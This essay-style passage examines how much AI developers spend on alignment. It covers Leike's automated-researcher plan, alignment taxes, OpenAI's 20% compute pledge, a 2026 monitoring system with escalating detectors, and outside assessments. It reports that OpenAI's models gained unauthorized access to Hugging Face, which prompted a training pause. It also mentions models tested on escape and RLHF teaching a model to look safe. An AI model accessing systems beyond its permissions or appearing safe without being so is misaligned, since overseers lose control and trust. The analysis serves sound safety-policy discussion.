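RLHF could use only a little more compute before the gains stopped, so a developer who wants to spend far more needs another method. Jan Leike made finding such a method a central aim of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which he began leading with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, in 2023. The team's task was to work out how to align systems much smarter than people. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview with Filan, Leike described the plan as a bet on turning compute into alignment. For example, a model could write many criticisms of an answer and a program could select the best, which uses more compute but gives human evaluators better help.

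The larger bet was on an automated alignment researcher, an AI system with roughly human ability that would work on aligning its successors. Leike wanted it to do at least 99% of the tasks in alignment research. If the remaining 1% still required people and was the bottleneck, the same staff could complete about 100 times as much research. With 99.9% of tasks automated, they could complete about 1,000 times as much. More processors would then run more automated researchers, so returns on compute might not diminish as quickly as they did for RLHF.

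Leike also took InstructGPT as a sign that alignment was easier than he had thought. He told Filan that RLHF was the first alignment method OpenAI had seriously tried on a real product, and that it had worked very well with little compute and not much data. In the 2022 argument, the low cost was a reason to shift a budget, but here Leike treated it as evidence about how hard the problem is. It is reasonable evidence, but only about systems whose work people can judge.

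An automated researcher could be worth using even if making it trustworthy greatly reduced its efficiency. In Leike's example from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a 1,000% alignment tax raises the cost of alignment research only from 1% to 11% of a new model's development cost. This assumes that the tax stays roughly constant. If the tax is much higher for each generation of automated researchers than for the one before, the taxes compound and the research soon becomes unaffordable.

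Leike also considers a case in which researchers need to find one solution that works for all later systems. In that case, the total cost must be below what humanity can raise before it is too late, and the percentage hardly matters.

The 1% is an assumption too, and whether an automated researcher would work is uncertain. In 2023 Leike said that his team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it not very useful. Filan objected that a system creative enough to solve alignment and able to plan toward a goal might itself be dangerous. If developers have to align such a system first, they may have solved much of the problem before it can help. Leike answered that most tasks could be small and self-contained, such as suggesting the next experiment after reading a paper, so the system would not need long-term goals of its own. People could check the suggestions one at a time. This seems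 plausible for single experiments, but choosing which line of research to pursue over several years is harder to divide up and check.

### Who would have paid anyway

A safety budget should also account for what companies will fund for commercial reasons. Leike told Filan that RLHF's success had made it more attractive for companies to invest in this kind of research, because RLHF made their models much more valuable. By mid-2023 OpenAI had moved the alignment of its current models to product and other teams. That project involved more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds, by Leike's estimate, while the Superalignment team had about 20.

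If companies are 90% likely to develop a technique without outside help, an independent funder who pays for it adds, on average, only about a tenth of its value, plus any benefit from having it earlier.

Some of the researchers who developed RLHF defend their early work by arguing that it made later safety research possible. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a reward based on people's judgments. Working on the simple version first gave researchers practice in training with such a reward. It also let them study real failures of RLHF instead of arguing about hypothetical ones, and it is hard to persuade others that a simple solution will fail before anyone has tried it.

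Critics reply that the same work sped up the development of more powerful AI. They argue that language models had been difficult to sell because they were hard to control and liable to embarrass the companies that deployed them. On this account, safety researchers removed that obstacle with RLHF, which helped the companies whose progress worried them. ChatGPT's success then drew in investment and intensified competition between Google and Microsoft.

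The defenders think RLHF contributed less. ChatGPT was free and easy to use, it had a stronger base model than GPT-3, and supervised training on good conversations might have worked nearly as well. They also argue that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became commercially important. Holding it back would have hidden what models could do, so progress might have come later but more abruptly.

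If companies would soon have developed RLHF themselves, as this defense holds, early research did little harm but also less good. Defenders answer that the head start was worth having because it let safety researchers move on to harder problems sooner. The dispute then depends on what they did with the extra time. Critics reasonably object, and some defenders agree, that many of the follow-up methods did not work well on models as weak as GPT-3. Researchers might have lost little by waiting for stronger models, when companies would have had their own reasons to develop RLHF.

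Neither side has a reliable estimate of the harm. In one exchange after ChatGPT's release, a defender guessed that the launch had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while a critic guessed 8 to 16. Both guesses were about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, not just RLHF.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* treats commercial appeal as an advantage. Its main example is RLHF, which leading companies adopted because they needed it to compete, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The ideal technique would reliably prevent disaster and improve performance so much that no competitor could do without it, so nobody would have to persuade companies to give up profit for safety.

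One objection from readers of the essay that is relevant to a budget is that RLHF combines training for helpfulness with training for harmlessness. Users might find a model even more capable if developers rewarded only helpfulness, so training it to refuse dangerous requests could still carry a positive alignment tax.

The other objection is that a technique can improve capability and still be costly. Suppose that $1 million of alignment training improves a model's performance by 5 points, but spending the same money on more pretraining would improve it by 8. The developer gives up 3 points by choosing alignment, even though the model gets better. In 2022 OpenAI claimed that, for its customers' tasks, RLHF improved performance more than spending the same money on pretraining would have. The essay gives a similar reply, arguing only that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective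 way to improve certain abilities.

A developer's safety scores may not show whether its spending on alignment made its models safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with models' general ability, so a larger model can look safer on such a test even if nobody has spent anything on alignment. To justify a safety budget, a developer should show a larger improvement than it would expect from the increase in general ability alone.

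Independent funders are better placed to support work with no commercial payoff. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created for independent research. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that this brought the fund's total to more than £27 million ($34 million). OpenAI said independent research should include ideas that would matter even if today's main methods stop working.

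That is a better fit for an independent funder than another round of ordinary RLHF, but the sums are modest. The fund could pay for about 4 to 19 projects as expensive as InstructGPT, using the earlier estimate of $1.75–8.98 million each. Its individual grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, so even a large one would be less than the low estimate for InstructGPT. Some projects may also receive computing resources, and theoretical work needs much less money. Still, grants of this size could not cover many experiments as large as those at leading companies.

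### What developers have promised and disclosed

OpenAI made its best-known spending pledge in July 2023, when it announced the Superalignment team and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike told Filan that the company wanted a share large enough to show it was serious, but small enough to leave compute for training leading models. These are sensible considerations for a company, but they aren't an estimate of how much alignment research was needed. Leike said the team did not know how much compute it would use and still had to work out how to spend it well.

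The wording left the size of the commitment unclear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reports that the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. If the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units a year, the team would get 20 units a year on the first reading and 5 on the second.

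The 20% pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by that date, including purchase orders. If OpenAI had kept the pledge and its total compute had doubled every year, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth, the team's share in the fourth year would have been 2.5% on the first reading and 0.6% on the second.

By most accounts, the team did not get the compute it was promised. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that its compute never came close to that amount, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more. They spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned. In April 2026, Tech Brew described a New Yorker report that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware.

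One of Kahn's sources said that the compute shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. After he resigned, Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. So the team apparently had uses for more, although it might not have been able to use the full 20% well. This is better evidence than InstructGPT's ratio that additional spending would be useful, because it concerns research that was short of compute at the time.

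*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) called for a much larger commitment, with at least a third of AI research and development budgets going to safety and ethical use. A third would be the best share in the earlier example if alignment's exponent were one third instead of 0.2. The proposal therefore has to rest on how much safety matters relative to greater capability, and evidence that RLHF takes little compute neither supports nor undermines it.

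Another figure of 20% appeared in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports it as the extra compute that OpenAI's new monitoring requires. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20% is added to the compute for whatever inference (running a model to produce output) the company monitors, and is not a fifth of the company's processors, budget or researchers. The percentage varies with the workload. If monitored inference takes half of a developer's compute, 20% monitoring overhead adds 10% to the total.

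OpenAI's system examines a model's internal activity token by token with detectors that take little compute, then passes suspicious cases to increasingly capable AI agents. Xataka reports that OpenAI required this monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applied it to all inference by Astra, a more capable model.

OpenAI paid for InstructGPT's RLHF run once, however often it used the model, whereas the cost of monitoring grows with every response. Monitoring therefore resembles what *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* calls a performance tax, at a rate of about 20%, twice the level that Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market. OpenAI may have been able to accept a higher tax because the requirement covered much of its own training and testing, where no customer could switch to a competitor.

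The commitments are hard to compare because each one measures something different.

| Commitment | Amount | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% over four years | Compute secured by July 2023 |
| Bengio and colleagues' proposal, 2024 | At least one third | AI research and development budgets |
| OpenAI's grant, 2026 | $7.5 million | No stated share |
| OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | About 20% extra | Compute for monitored inference |

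None of these figures gives the share of a company's current spending that goes to alignment. A useful disclosure would include that share, the amount of compute actually delivered and a definition of what counts as alignment. It would also separate work that customers pay for from work on problems that products don't yet have.

A developer can also commit to letting outsiders check its work. In November 2026, OpenAI began giving four research organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for a secure on-site environment, disputes and publication. A commitment to give access doesn't specify an amount of spending, but outsiders can tell more easily whether they have received access than whether an internal team has received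 20% of a company's compute.

### What a delay costs

Training compute can be a small part of the cost of alignment when a developer has to stop work to fix a problem. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xataka reports that this led the company to halt reinforcement learning on Astra for two weeks.

Anthropic saw no need for a pause of its own, according to Constantin's article of August 19. But at the end of that month, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. There is no published cost for either pause. If the processors did other useful work in the meantime, multiplying their cost by the length of the pause would overstate the loss.

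Delaying a release can cost much more than leaving processors idle. In a hypothetical case Leike described to Filan, a new model would earn $1 billion a week, but some experts still doubt that it is safe. The company waits a week, the tests are inconclusive, and the experts ask for more time. A two-week delay would cost $2 billion, over 200 times the high estimate for the whole InstructGPT project. Alignment work that safely shortened the wait by one day would be worth about $143 million.

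The real figure would usually be lower, because customers can keep using an older model and some of the revenue is delayed rather than lost. But even if a day's delay cost only a tenth as much, avoiding a single day would save more than InstructGPT's entire estimated cost. A company that is determined not to release unsafe models therefore has a strong commercial reason to invest in alignment before it needs the results.

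The same pressure gives a company a reason to lower its standards. Leike proposed getting much better at measuring how aligned a model is, so that experts would have less to disagree about. More RLHF could make alignment harder to measure if it taught the model to look safe without being safe. Better tests would be valuable even if they showed that the company should not release the model, because the company could start fixing it sooner.

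Waiting can also hurt safety. Filan pointed out that a company that holds back a model can't use it for alignment research in the meantime, and Leike agreed. This applies only if the company also withholds the model from its own researchers. A limited internal release could preserve some of the benefit while the company delays the public release, provided that it can contain and monitor the model.

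*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. If OpenAI enforces these reviews, it has to spend as much on alignment as a model needs to pass them, or delay the model.

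InstructGPT's compute ratio is little help in estimating how much to spend on alignment. Much of the work OpenAI now describes, such as cutting training systems off from the internet and having its strongest models try to escape, was not part of the 2022 project.
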